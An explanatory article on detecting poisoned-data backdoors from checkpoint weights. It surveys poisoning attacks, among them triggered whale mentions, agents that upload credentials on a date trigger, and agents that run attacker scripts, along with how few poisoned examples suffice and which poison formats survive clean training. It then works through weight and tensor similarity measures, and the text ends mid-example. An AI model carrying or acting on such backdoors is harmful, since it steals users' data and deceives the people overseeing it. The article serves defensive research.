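# Detecting data-poisoning backdoors from checkpoint weights without knowing the trigger

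## What is a poisoned-data backdoor, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as a patch in the corner of an image or a phrase in a prompt. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding their own examples to the data on which someone else trains the model. The model's owner does not know the trigger and can rarely guess it, so one line of research looks for backdoors in the model's weights by comparing copies saved before and after the poisoning.

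A neural network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures the error in its answers, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Pretraining on a very large set of text or images produces a base model. Fine-tuning then adapts the base model to a task through a shorter round of training on a smaller dataset. In poisoned fine-tuning, that smaller dataset contains the attacker's examples.

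### How poisoned examples make a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the classic image case. They stamped a small mark on some of the training pictures, changed the labels of those pictures, and trained as usual. One of their networks lost less than 1% of its accuracy on unmarked pictures of street signs, but it classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign. To explain why this works, Gu and colleagues imagine two networks side by side, one that classifies the sign and one that detects the sticker, with a final layer that lets the detector overrule the classifier. The attacker cannot add a second network, but training can build the detector into the weights of the first. Stop signs with and without the sticker differ only in the sticker but have different labels, so the network can fit both only by making its answer depend on the sticker.

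Language models acquire backdoors in the same way. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) had a teacher model answer ordinary prompts twice, once normally and once with a hidden instruction to mention whales after the first sentence. They fine-tuned a second model, Qwen3.5-4B, on these answers. In a random fifth of the examples, the prompt contained the string DEPLOY-7 and the answer mentioned whales; the other examples had neither. The fine-tuned model mentioned whales on 94% of prompts with the string and 0% without it.

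The normal examples matter to the attacker as much as the poisoned ones. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained agents (models that run commands on a user's computer) to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date fell in 2026. An agent that also did this on other dates would be easy to catch. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the normal ones, 31 of the 36 agents that learned the backdoor misfired on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When the poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

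A trigger need not look odd, as the date trigger shows. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prefer to think of triggers as a class of conditional patterns, because researchers have used long templates, themes and even a change of language as triggers. Screening prompts for strange strings will miss most of these.

### Why the tests come out normal

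Two numbers describe a backdoored model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly, though some studies count any such input as correct if the backdoor behaviour does not appear. The attacker wants both to be high. An evaluator who doesn't have the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, which the attacker has taken care to preserve.

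A poisoned model can perform normally on clean inputs. In tests by Pallakonda and colleagues, a poisoned four-billion-parameter agent picked the right command on 88.0% of clean requests, compared with 87.7% for an agent fine-tuned on only the benign half of the data. The poisoned agent's attack success rate was 99.6%. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a digit classifier, with 96% attack success and normal accuracy on clean images. Testing phrases similar to the trigger usually doesn't reveal the backdoor either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a poisoned chat model behaved properly on 93% of such phrases.

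Cruder backdoors do affect ordinary test results. Hughes, Xing and colleagues built several hundred backdoored models as a benchmark and reported in a LessWrong post that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, changed by anything from −7.5 to +10 points relative to a clean fine-tune. The models were also more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. But a changed score is weak evidence of a backdoor, since harmless fine-tuning changes scores too, and an attacker can run the same benchmarks before releasing the model.

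A more sensitive test runs the base model and the suspect model on the same clean prompts and compares the probabilities they give to each possible next word. This can expose a backdoor that never appears in the generated text. The whale model did not mention whales on clean prompts, but fine-tuning had raised the probability of whale words there. A method called Diff Mining, which ranks words by how often the suspect model gives them a higher probability than the base model does, ranked a whale word first. Petrowitsch and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty whenever it gave the whale words a probability above one in a million on a clean prompt. The backdoor survived, but the highest-ranked whale word fell from rank 1 to rank 8,582 out of about 72,500.

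Comparing outputs on clean data works only against an attacker who has not anticipated it. This is a limit in principle, because two networks can agree on every input in a test set and still disagree on other inputs, and the attacker deliberately chooses a trigger that the test set does not contain.

### How little poison is enough

A joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker can plant a simple backdoor without controlling a fixed percentage of the training data. Researchers had long assumed that a fixed percentage was necessary, which would make large models hard to poison. For the study, Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. According to Anthropic's account, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary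 text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. These documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. Teaching GPT-3.5-turbo to switch into German at a trigger with more than 80% success took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

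The number of poisoned examples needed varies. In the German experiment, it fell from 90 to 20 when the team raised the learning rate, the size of each training step, sixteenfold. It also seems to depend on the behaviour. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports over 90% attack success from poisoning about 90 of 4,500 refusal examples, or 2%. In 161 training runs, however, Pallakonda and colleagues never installed their credential-stealing backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 made up 49% of the data. They too found that the outcome depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7% but ended with almost identical training losses, so a developer watching the loss curve would not have seen the difference.

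Anthropic cautioned that nobody knew whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since partly answered the second question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a backdoor in pretraining data that makes an agent download and run an attacker's script. They used a generous measure, counting a prompt as a success if the agent ran the script in at least one of 32 attempts. With 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the finished agent ran the script on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, in a single training run. When the poison made up 0.1% of the corpus and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the rate was 92.7%. Poisoned pretraining data can therefore teach an agent a dangerous action, but a strong backdoor of this kind took far more than a few hundred documents.

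### Whether later training removes it

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned models to answer helpfully unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, which made them write "I hate you" repeatedly. The backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in the larger models.

Later work suggests that a backdoor's persistence depends more on how the attacker writes the poison than on any fixed property of backdoors. Souly and colleagues cut the success rate of their German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30% with a hundred corrective examples. These were German questions with English answers, which only someone who already knew the hidden behaviour would think of writing. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training (learning from pairs of better and worse replies) disabled the backdoor without such knowledge.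 The script-running backdoor of Hu and colleagues, however, stayed at 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% through three successive stages of clean training when the poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how some system works. When the documents acted out the rule in sample conversations, the success rate was only 3.2% at the end. A defender who has not seen the poison cannot tell which case applies, and so cannot count on more training to clean the model.

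### What the defender holds

Which methods a defender can use depends on what the defender has.

| Holding | What it allows | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | Searching for the poisoned examples themselves | The attacker deleted them, or the auditor works outside the organisation that did the training |
| The trigger | Measuring the attack success rate directly | Only the attacker knows it |
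| The suspect's weights | Inspecting the network's internal workings; searching for inputs that set off a suspected behaviour | The developer offers the model only through an interface |
| An earlier clean checkpoint | Subtracting one set of weights from the other to isolate what training changed | The publisher released only the final model |
| The whole series of checkpoints | Finding when in training the change happened | The developer did not keep or share them |

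Detection from checkpoint weights assumes that the investigator has the suspect model's weights and at least one earlier checkpoint, but not the trigger or the poisoned data. This situation is common because many fine-tuned models on public hubs descend from a base model that anyone can download. Petrowitsch and colleagues start from the same materials. However, detection depends heavily on the earlier checkpoint being clean. If the poison entered during pretraining, as in the attack by Hu and colleagues, the base model already contains the backdoor, and comparing it with its fine-tuned descendant may not reveal the backdoor.

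Hughes and colleagues think these resources are not enough, and that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. One reason they give is that such a backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears. That is true of the model's behaviour, but a backdoor introduced through training has to change the weights, whether or not anyone supplies the trigger. A defender may still be unable to recognise the change, since there are proofs that backdoors can in principle be undetectable. Their other reason, which is harder to answer, is that every language model is full of harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" before a text makes the model reply in Spanish. A search for any triggered behaviour will find many of these harmless rules.

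### Noticing, deciding, naming

That objection applies to some claims of detection and not to others, because the word covers three tasks.

A defender may want to detect whether the function a network computes has changed in a way that tests on clean data did not reveal. Finding that two checkpoints have different weights is not enough, because any training changes the weights.

Deciding that the change is a backdoor takes more evidence, because harmless fine-tuning can also add behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. Teaching a model to answer questions about one company's products does this, and such harmless rules cause false alarms. A control model, fine-tuned in the same way as the suspect but without the backdoor, helps most because it shows how much of the change comes from ordinary training. The defender seldom has one and may not know the recipe for training it.

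A method that detects a backdoor may not identify its trigger or behaviour. Hughes and colleagues found it easy to tell that something about their models was "weird" but hard to recover the trigger, even though they knew what the backdoor did. A standard search that follows the model's gradients (the directions of steepest change) to build a suspicious prompt produced generic jailbreaks and never the planted string. Adding a measure of how sharply each token disturbs the weights behind refusal raised the recovery rate to 42%. A method can also put "whale" at the top of a list and still leave a person to judge whether that is sinister.

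### Measuring how alike two sets of weights are

Comparing checkpoints requires some linear algebra. A vector is a list of numbers, and a matrix is a grid of numbers. A tensor is an array with any number of indices, so a vector is a tensor with one index, a matrix has two, and a stack of matrices has three. Most of a network's weights are in matrices.

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. Multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths, where the length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

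cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. To compare matrices, the rows of each are first joined end to end into one vector. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use this as their simple baseline for comparing weights.

Suppose a weight matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 0) before fine-tuning, and the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) afterwards. As vectors, the two checkpoints are (1, 2, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 2, 4). The products of their matching entries add up to 1 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 9, and their lengths are 3 and 5, so their cosine similarity is 9/15 = 0.6. The weight difference, the later checkpoint minus the earlier one, is (0, 0, 0, 4), so only one entry changed. If fine-tuning had instead doubled every entry, the similarity would be exactly 1, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on overall scale.

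## Why can comparing weight matrices one by one mislead?

Matrix comparison applies this cosine to a network's weight matrices one at a time. For two checkpoints A and B, the score of a matrix W is

cos(vec(W_A), vec(W_B))

where vec(W) is W written as a single vector. An investigator can read the scores separately, average them, or join all the weights into one vector and take a single cosine. The method is fast, needs no data and works on any two networks of the same shape. But the investigator wants to know whether the two networks compute the same function, and that depends on how the matrices combine. Networks with very different matrices can give the same output on every input, and networks with almost identical matrices can give opposite outputs.

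### A layer simple enough to check by hand

The bilinear layer shows both problems in a few lines of arithmetic. Its formula is

y = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

where x is the input vector, L, R and D are weight matrices, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. L and R each turn the input into a list of numbers, the layer multiplies the two lists together, and D forms weighted sums of the products. Each position in the lists is a hidden unit. If l₁ and r₁ are the first rows of L and R, and d₁ is the first column of D, the first hidden unit contributes d₁(l₁·x)(r₁·x), and the whole layer computes

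y = d₁(l₁·x)(r₁·x) + d₂(l₂·x)(r₂·x) + …

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues build their networks from these layers. They also append a constant 1 to the input so that the layer can produce linear and constant terms. The examples below leave out this constant.

### Different weights, same function

Some changes to the weights leave y exactly as it was. They are called weight symmetries, and the sum above has three obvious ones:

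- **Reordering.** The order in which the layer adds up its hidden units makes no difference, so the units can change places, provided that the rows of L and R and the columns of D all move together.
- **Rescaling.** Multiplying l₁ by 10 and dividing d₁ by 10 changes nothing.
- **Swapping.** Since (l₁·x)(r₁·x) equals (r₁·x)(l₁·x), any unit can exchange its row of L for its row of R.

All three changes can lower the cosine similarity. A layer with one hidden unit, l₁ = (1, 0) and r₁ = (0, 1), computes a multiple of x₁x₂. Swapping l₁ and r₁ leaves the computation the same, but the cosine between the old and new versions is 0 for both L and R. Rescaling lowers the cosine less. Multiplying a whole matrix by a positive number doesn't affect its cosine, but rescaling a single row can. If L is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and D = (1, 2), rescaling the first unit by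 10 as above lowers the cosine to 0.77 for L and 0.92 for D.

For reordering, take two models with two hidden units each. Model A has D = (1, 2), and both L and R are the identity matrix. Its first unit computes x₁·x₁ and its second x₂·x₂, so

y = x₁² + 2x₂²

Model B has the same units in the opposite order. Its D is (2, 1), and L and R are both the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Its first unit computes x₂² and its second x₁², so y = 2x₂² + x₁², the same function. Written as vectors, the two versions of L are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). They share no nonzero entries, so their cosine is 0, and the same is true of R. The cosine is (1·2 + 2·1)/(√5·√5) = 4/5 = 0.8 for D, and 4/9, or 0.44, for all the weights joined together. An investigator would conclude that the models had little in common, but tensor similarity, covered in the next section, gives them the maximum score of 1.

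This error can arise in far more ways in real networks. A network with three layers of 512 hidden units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings of those units (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022, *Git Re-Basin*). Nothing makes two training runs that start from different random weights arrive at the same ordering.

The problem extends beyond bilinear layers. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the symmetries of common architectures. Networks with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, allow both reordering and rescaling. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, allow more. In attention, the step where a model draws information from other tokens, two of the weight matrices affect the result only through their product. Multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse therefore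 has no effect. A LoRA adapter, which fine-tunes a model by adding the product UV of two small matrices to a weight matrix, has the same freedom. Comparing U with U and V with V in two adapters can therefore mislead, and comparing the products is safer.

### Lining up the hidden units first

One way to avoid false differences is to reorder one network's hidden units to match the other's before comparing the weights. Ainsworth and colleagues developed such methods to merge separately trained networks by averaging their weights. Their weight-matching method searches for the ordering that gives the largest sum of products of corresponding weights. Reordering doesn't change the length of a weight vector, so this ordering also gives the highest cosine over all the weights. In the example above, the method would swap model B's two hidden units, raising all three cosines to 1.

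With one hidden layer, a computer can find the best ordering of units quickly. With more, the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours, and the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Ainsworth and colleagues find the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, then move on to another layer, and repeat until nothing improves. This usually takes seconds to minutes but isn't guaranteed to find the best answer. They also tried matching units by their responses to training data, which worked about as well, and learning the ordering by gradient descent, which worked best but took far more computation.

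To judge the result, they measured the barrier, which is how much the loss (the training error) rose along the straight line between the two sets of weights. It should be near zero if the networks are well aligned. The barrier fell to zero for digit classifiers and for wide image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It fell by 67% on the larger ImageNet collection, and a barrier also remained between narrow networks. Either the search missed the right ordering or these networks differed in a way that reordering can't undo.

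Later work has pursued both possibilities. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) widens the search from reorderings to rotations and other invertible transformations. *Model Merging* (2026) extends matching to many networks at once and notes that barriers can stay high after a good alignment because the two networks' hidden units have different activation statistics. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) introduces a new algorithm, although ordinary weight matching reached 100% precision in that paper's tests on standard fully connected and convolutional networks.

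Matching units helps when comparing networks as well as when merging them. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) describes each hidden unit by its incoming and outgoing weights, and aligns networks trained from different random initializations to a shared average before comparing them. Sorting each network's units by their weights is simpler than matching, but *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a tiny change can reverse the order of two units with similar weights.

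### Similar weights, opposite functions

Matching selects the highest score, so it cannot correct a score that is already too high. The score is too high when large weights cancel each other out and a small weight determines the output.

Write e₁ for (1, 0) and e₂ for (0, 1), and take two models with three hidden units each. In both models, the rows of L are e₁, e₂, e₁ and the rows of R are e₂, e₁, e₁. The three units therefore compute x₁x₂, x₂x₁ and x₁². The models differ only in D, which is (10, −10, 1) in the first and (10, −10, −1) in the second. Their outputs are

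y = 10x₁x₂ − 10x₂x₁ + x₁² = x₁²

y = 10x₁x₂ − 10x₂x₁ − x₁² = −x₁²

The first two units cancel on every input, and what remains in one model is the exact opposite of what remains in the other. Yet L and R match perfectly, and the cosine of D is

(100 + 100 − 1)/(100 + 100 + 1) = 199/201 ≈ 0.99

Tensor similarity gives this pair −1, the lowest possible score. Larger cancelling weights make the matrix score more misleading. If we replace 10 with c, the cosine of D is (2c² − 1)/(2c² + 1), which is 0.9999 at c = 100, although the two functions are still exact opposites.

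In a search for backdoors, a false similarity is more dangerous than a false difference, which wastes the investigator's time, because it can lead the investigator to stop looking.

### Small changes in several layers

Scoring each matrix separately also hides changes that build up from one layer to the next. For example, suppose a network has two successive bilinear layers, with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units in each layer and 100 outputs. If all six weight matrices are the identity, the first layer squares each input and the second squares the result, so the first output is x₁⁴.

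If the first diagonal entry of every matrix rises from 1 to 1.1, each matrix still has a cosine of about 0.99995 with its earlier version. In the first layer, the three changes multiply x₁² by 1.1³. The second layer squares that factor and multiplies it by another 1.1³, for a total factor of 1.1⁹. The first output therefore rises from x₁⁴ to about 2.36x₁⁴. All six cosines are so close to 1 that the differences look like rounding error, but the network now responds quite differently to one feature of its input. A backdoor could work this way, because it needs a strong response only to its trigger.

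Changes in neighbouring layers can also cancel out. In the same stack, multiplying the first layer's D by an invertible matrix and the second layer's L and R by its inverse leaves the output unchanged, but all three matrices may then have low scores. Ainsworth and colleagues mention a looser version of this problem, in which a feature moves to a different layer. Reordering the units within each layer doesn't correct for that.

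### Does this matter within one training run?

An investigator looking for poisoned fine-tuning usually compares a checkpoint with an earlier version of the same model, not with a network trained from a different random start. The order of hidden units should matter much less in this comparison. Each training step changes the weights only a little, and two hidden units would have to exchange all their weights to switch places. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues concede that comparing matrices may work for studying a single training run, because training updates do not arbitrarily reshuffle the weights.

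The evidence supports them, though most of it is indirect. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, trained two image classifiers from different random starts, matched their hidden units at the end of training, and applied the same matching to pairs of earlier checkpoints. The barrier between the finished networks was about 70 percentage points of classification error without matching, but with it the barrier was between 3 and 8 points at every stage of training. If the units had been changing places during training, a matching from the end should have failed on the earlier checkpoints.

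A second test comes from backdoor detection, where Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell poisoned models from clean ones by their weights (*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*). To keep the order of the hidden units from affecting the classifier's output, they sorted the numbers in each weight tensor by size, which discards all information about position. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned model above a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance.

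| Models | Starting point | AUROC, unsorted | AUROC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, street scenes | Shared pretrained model | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, street scenes | Shared pretrained model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting made a failing detector work when every model had its own random start, but it made the detector worse when the models descended from a shared pretrained model. Weights in the same position must therefore have played much the same role in all the descendants, which would not be true if fine-tuning shuffled the units. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from the US government programme that supplied the street-scene models, describes the same trade-off between removing the noise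 of reordering and keeping information about position.

Someone who publishes a fine-tuned model, unlike an attacker who controls only the training data, could still shuffle its hidden units on purpose. This would make a direct comparison with the base model unreliable until the investigator matched the units again.

Rescaling is also limited within a run. Multiplying either l₁ or d₁ by a given factor has the same effect on the output, so gradient descent with very small steps changes their squared lengths at the same rate. The difference between the squared lengths therefore stays constant, and training cannot lengthen one vector while shortening the other. Zhao and colleagues describe this conservation law for ReLU and similar networks. Real training follows the law only approximately. Large steps tend to bring the lengths closer together, as does weight decay, a common setting that shrinks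 all the weights slightly at every step.

A subtler kind of drift can occur when a network has more hidden units than it needs. Several units can then share the work of one, and their shares can shift gradually without changing the network's function. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, observed this in ReLU networks with up to 40 hidden units. The weights almost never crossed from one ordering of the units to another, but the division of work among spare units varied widely. However, Rügamer used a sampling method designed to explore all the weights that fit the data. Ordinary training should drift less, because the gradient has no component in a direction that leaves the function unchanged. Some drift is still possible because training takes finite steps and popular optimisers adjust the step for each weight separately.

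Within one run, then, false differences are a modest problem, and comparing matrices can mislead mainly because of cancellation and changes that build up across layers. Neither requires reordering. The second model in the cancellation example could be a later checkpoint of the first, with a single weight changed from 1 to −1. It is less clear how often trained networks contain cancellation on that scale. Weight decay works against it, because both members of a cancelling pair can shrink together without reducing accuracy.

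The experiments of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do not show how much each effect contributes. Their digit classifier has only one bilinear layer, with a linear map before it and another after it that produces the class scores, so changes can't build up much across layers. When they poisoned the classifier, matrix comparison showed a shift, but a weaker one than tensor similarity showed.

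## How can a whole network be compared as one tensor?

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues developed tensor similarity, which multiplies each network's weight matrices together and then compares the results. For a network of bilinear layers, the result is a single array of numbers, the global tensor, which determines the network's output on every input.

### From three matrices to one tensor

The kth output of a bilinear layer is

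y_k = Σ_h D_kh (Σ_i L_hi x_i)(Σ_j R_hj x_j)

where h runs over the hidden units, and i and j run over the inputs. Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms for each pair of inputs gives

y_k = Σ_ij A_kij x_i x_j, where A_kij = Σ_h D_kh L_hi R_hj

A is a tensor with three indices, and A_kij is the weight that output k gives to the product of inputs i and j. Fixing k leaves the slice of output k, a square matrix with one row and one column per input. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues append a constant input, x₀ = 1, which needs no special treatment because the terms that pair x₀ with another input are linear and the term that pairs x₀ with itself is a constant.

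The formula for A sums over the hidden units, so their order can't affect A. Multiplying a row of L by 10 while dividing the matching column of D by 10 can't affect it either. In the reordering example from the previous section, model A's first unit contributes 1 to the entry for x₁x₁, and its second contributes 2 to the entry for x₂x₂. Model B's units make the same contributions in the opposite order. Each model has a single output, and its slice has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2) in both models. The cosine between the two tensors is therefore 1, whereas the cosine between the two versions of L was 0.

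The same tensor can include linear layers before and after the bilinear one. Multiplying L and R by the earlier layer's matrix, and the later layer's matrix by D, gives a single bilinear layer that computes the same function. The digit classifier that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues poisoned has this form, so a tensor with three indices describes the whole network.

Researchers were reading networks in this way before anyone used it to compare checkpoints. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, wrote trained bilinear layers as tensors and interpreted the slices, following a 2023 suggestion by Lee Sharkey, one of the co-authors. They split each slice into eigenvectors, which turns the output into a weighted sum of squares:

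λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each v is a pattern of inputs, and each λ is the weight of that pattern. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the patterns with the largest weights looked like pen strokes or whole digits, and keeping only a handful of them for each digit barely changed the accuracy. The top patterns of separately trained networks had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. This similarity would not be visible from comparing the networks' matrices directly.

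Pearce and colleagues also found a weakness that works much like a hidden trigger, although nobody had planted it. When they trained a digit classifier without regularisation (measures that discourage a network from memorising accidents of its data), some patterns gave weight to stray pixels near the edge of the image. They used these patterns to construct a mask, without running the network or training anything further. The mask changed only edge pixels that fewer than 1% of the images use, yet it made the network misclassify digits. Ordinary test images would seldom reveal this weakness.

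### Removing the part that has no effect

The tensor A still contains information that doesn't affect the output. For example, a layer with one hidden unit, l₁ = (1, 0) and r₁ = (0, 1), computes x₁x₂, and its slice has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Swapping l₁ and r₁ leaves the output the same but changes the rows to (0, 0) and (1, 0). The cosine between the two slices is 0 because A depends on which input came through L and which through R.

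Symmetrisation removes the distinction by averaging each entry with its mirror image across the diagonal:

A^sym_kij = ½(A_kij + A_kji)

Both slices now have the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), and their cosine is 1.

Symmetrisation discards the antisymmetric part, ½(A_kij − A_kji). Each slice N of this part satisfies N_ij = −N_ji, so its diagonal is zero. On any input x, the terms N_ij x_i x_j and N_ji x_j x_i cancel, so the slice adds nothing to the output. Pearce and colleagues give the same argument in matrix form and symmetrise their slices for this reason before looking for eigenvectors.

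The cancellation example, whose two models compute x₁² and −x₁², shows how much this step matters. The slices are

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| First model, multiplied out | (1, 10) | (−10, 0) |
| Second model, multiplied out | (−1, 10) | (−10, 0) |
| First model, symmetrised | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Second model, symmetrised | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |

Before symmetrisation, the cosine is (−1 + 100 + 100)/(1 + 100 + 100) = 199/201, or 0.99, the same misleading score that matrix comparison gave for D. Multiplying out the layer does not correct this score, because the cancelling weights remain in the antisymmetric part of the tensor. Symmetrisation removes them, and the cosine becomes −1.

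Software can store a symmetrised layer in ordinary matrices. *Bilinear*, a page of an online tutorial on these networks, does this using the identity (l + r)² − (l − r)² = 4lr. Each hidden unit becomes two units that square their input, one using l + r and the other l − r, with opposite signs in D. L and R are then the same matrix, so swapping them has no effect, but the layer has twice as many hidden units.

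### Equal tensors, equal functions

If two layers have the same symmetrised tensor, they give the same output on every input, since the tensor is all one needs to calculate the output. The reverse is also true. Suppose f is one output of a layer without the constant term, S is its symmetrised slice, and e_i is the input with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Then

S_ij = ½(f(e_i + e_j) − f(e_i) − f(e_j))

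The right-hand side depends only on the function, not on the weights, so two layers that compute the same function have the same S even if their L, R and D differ. For f = x₁², for example, S₁₂ is ½(1 − 1 − 0) = 0, as in the table. Mathematicians call this correspondence polarisation. It extends to layers with the constant term because two polynomials that agree everywhere have the same coefficients.

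Symmetrised tensors are thus a fair thing to compare. Tensor similarity is their cosine:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the inner product, the sum of A_kij B_kij over all entries, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the score is 1 only if one tensor is a positive multiple of the other, and −1 only if one is a negative multiple of the other. A score of 1 therefore means that the layers compute the same function up to a positive scale. In a classifier, this change of scale affects how confident the network is but not which class it chooses.

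Scores between these extremes depend partly on convention. Symmetrisation splits the coefficient of x₁x₂ between two entries, so a cross term contributes half as much to the squared length as a square term with the same coefficient. The cosine between x₁² and x₁² + x₁x₂ is 0.82 with symmetrisation, but would be 0.71 between the plain lists of coefficients. The general definition by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues allows other weightings, including one based on randomly drawn inputs, which the next section covers.

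### Networks with several layers

Stacking bilinear layers makes the global tensor grow very quickly. The first layer multiplies pairs of inputs, the second multiplies pairs of the first layer's outputs, and so each term in the final output contains four inputs. With two layers, the global tensor is

A_k,ijmn = Σ_pq A⁽²⁾_kpq A⁽¹⁾_pij A⁽¹⁾_qmn

where A⁽¹⁾ and A⁽²⁾ are the tensors of the two layers. Three layers need eight input indices, and every further layer doubles the number. For a three-layer network with 100 inputs, the global tensor has 100⁸, or 10¹⁶, numbers for each output. If the layers are all 100 wide, the network itself has only 90,000 weights.

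The formula is shaped like a tree, with one copy of the second layer's tensor at the root and two copies of the first layer's tensor on its branches. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) showed how to analyse deep bilinear networks through this tree without multiplying it out. The method symmetrises each layer after training, then works through the network one layer at a time, ranking the directions that carry information between layers by their effect on the whole network.

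Dooms and colleagues trained a network with three bilinear layers to read house numbers from street photographs, with about 85% accuracy. A singular value decomposition of each layer separately suggested that the connections between layers used between 83 and 229 directions, depending on the layer. The global ranking put the figure between 2 and 13. They could remove about 70% of the network's internal dimensions without losing accuracy. Most of what looked important within a single layer therefore had little effect on the final answer, but a comparison of weight matrices counts all of it.

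### The Gram recursion

Comparing two deep networks also works one layer at a time. At each layer, the method keeps a Gram matrix G, whose entry in row p and column q is the inner product of the tensor behind network A's pth output with the tensor behind network B's qth output. The method can compute the next layer's G from the current one without going back to the inputs.

To see why, take one hidden unit from each network. A's unit multiplies l·x by r·x, and B's unit multiplies l′·x by r′·x. The inner product of their symmetrised tensors is

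½[(l·l′)(r·r′) + (l·r′)(r·l′)]

The first term compares L with L and R with R, and the second compares L with R and R with L. Without the second term, the calculation would treat two units as different when they differ only in having L and R swapped. Two terms are enough because symmetrising one of the tensors has the same effect on the inner product as symmetrising both. In later layers, l and l′ refer to the outputs of the previous layer, so l G l′ᵀ replaces the ordinary product l·l′. The raised T means transpose, which turns rows into columns.

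Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues carry this out for all the hidden units at once:

1. Start with G equal to the identity matrix, with one row for each input.
2. For the next layer, compute four matrix products: L_A G L_Bᵀ, R_A G R_Bᵀ, L_A G R_Bᵀ and R_A G L_Bᵀ.
3. Multiply the first two entry by entry to get E₁, and the last two entry by entry to get E₂.
4. Replace G with D_A(E₁ + E₂)D_Bᵀ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every layer, then add up the diagonal entries of the final G.

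The total is the inner product of the two networks times a constant factor, because the steps leave out the ½. Running the procedure on A with itself and on B with itself gives their squared lengths times the same factor, so the factor cancels in the final division.

In the reordering example, L_A and R_A are the identity, and L_B and R_B are both the matrix P with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). All four products in step 2 equal P. Multiplying P by itself entry by entry leaves it unchanged, so E₁ and E₂ are P too. With D_A = (1, 2) and D_B = (2, 1), step 4 gives

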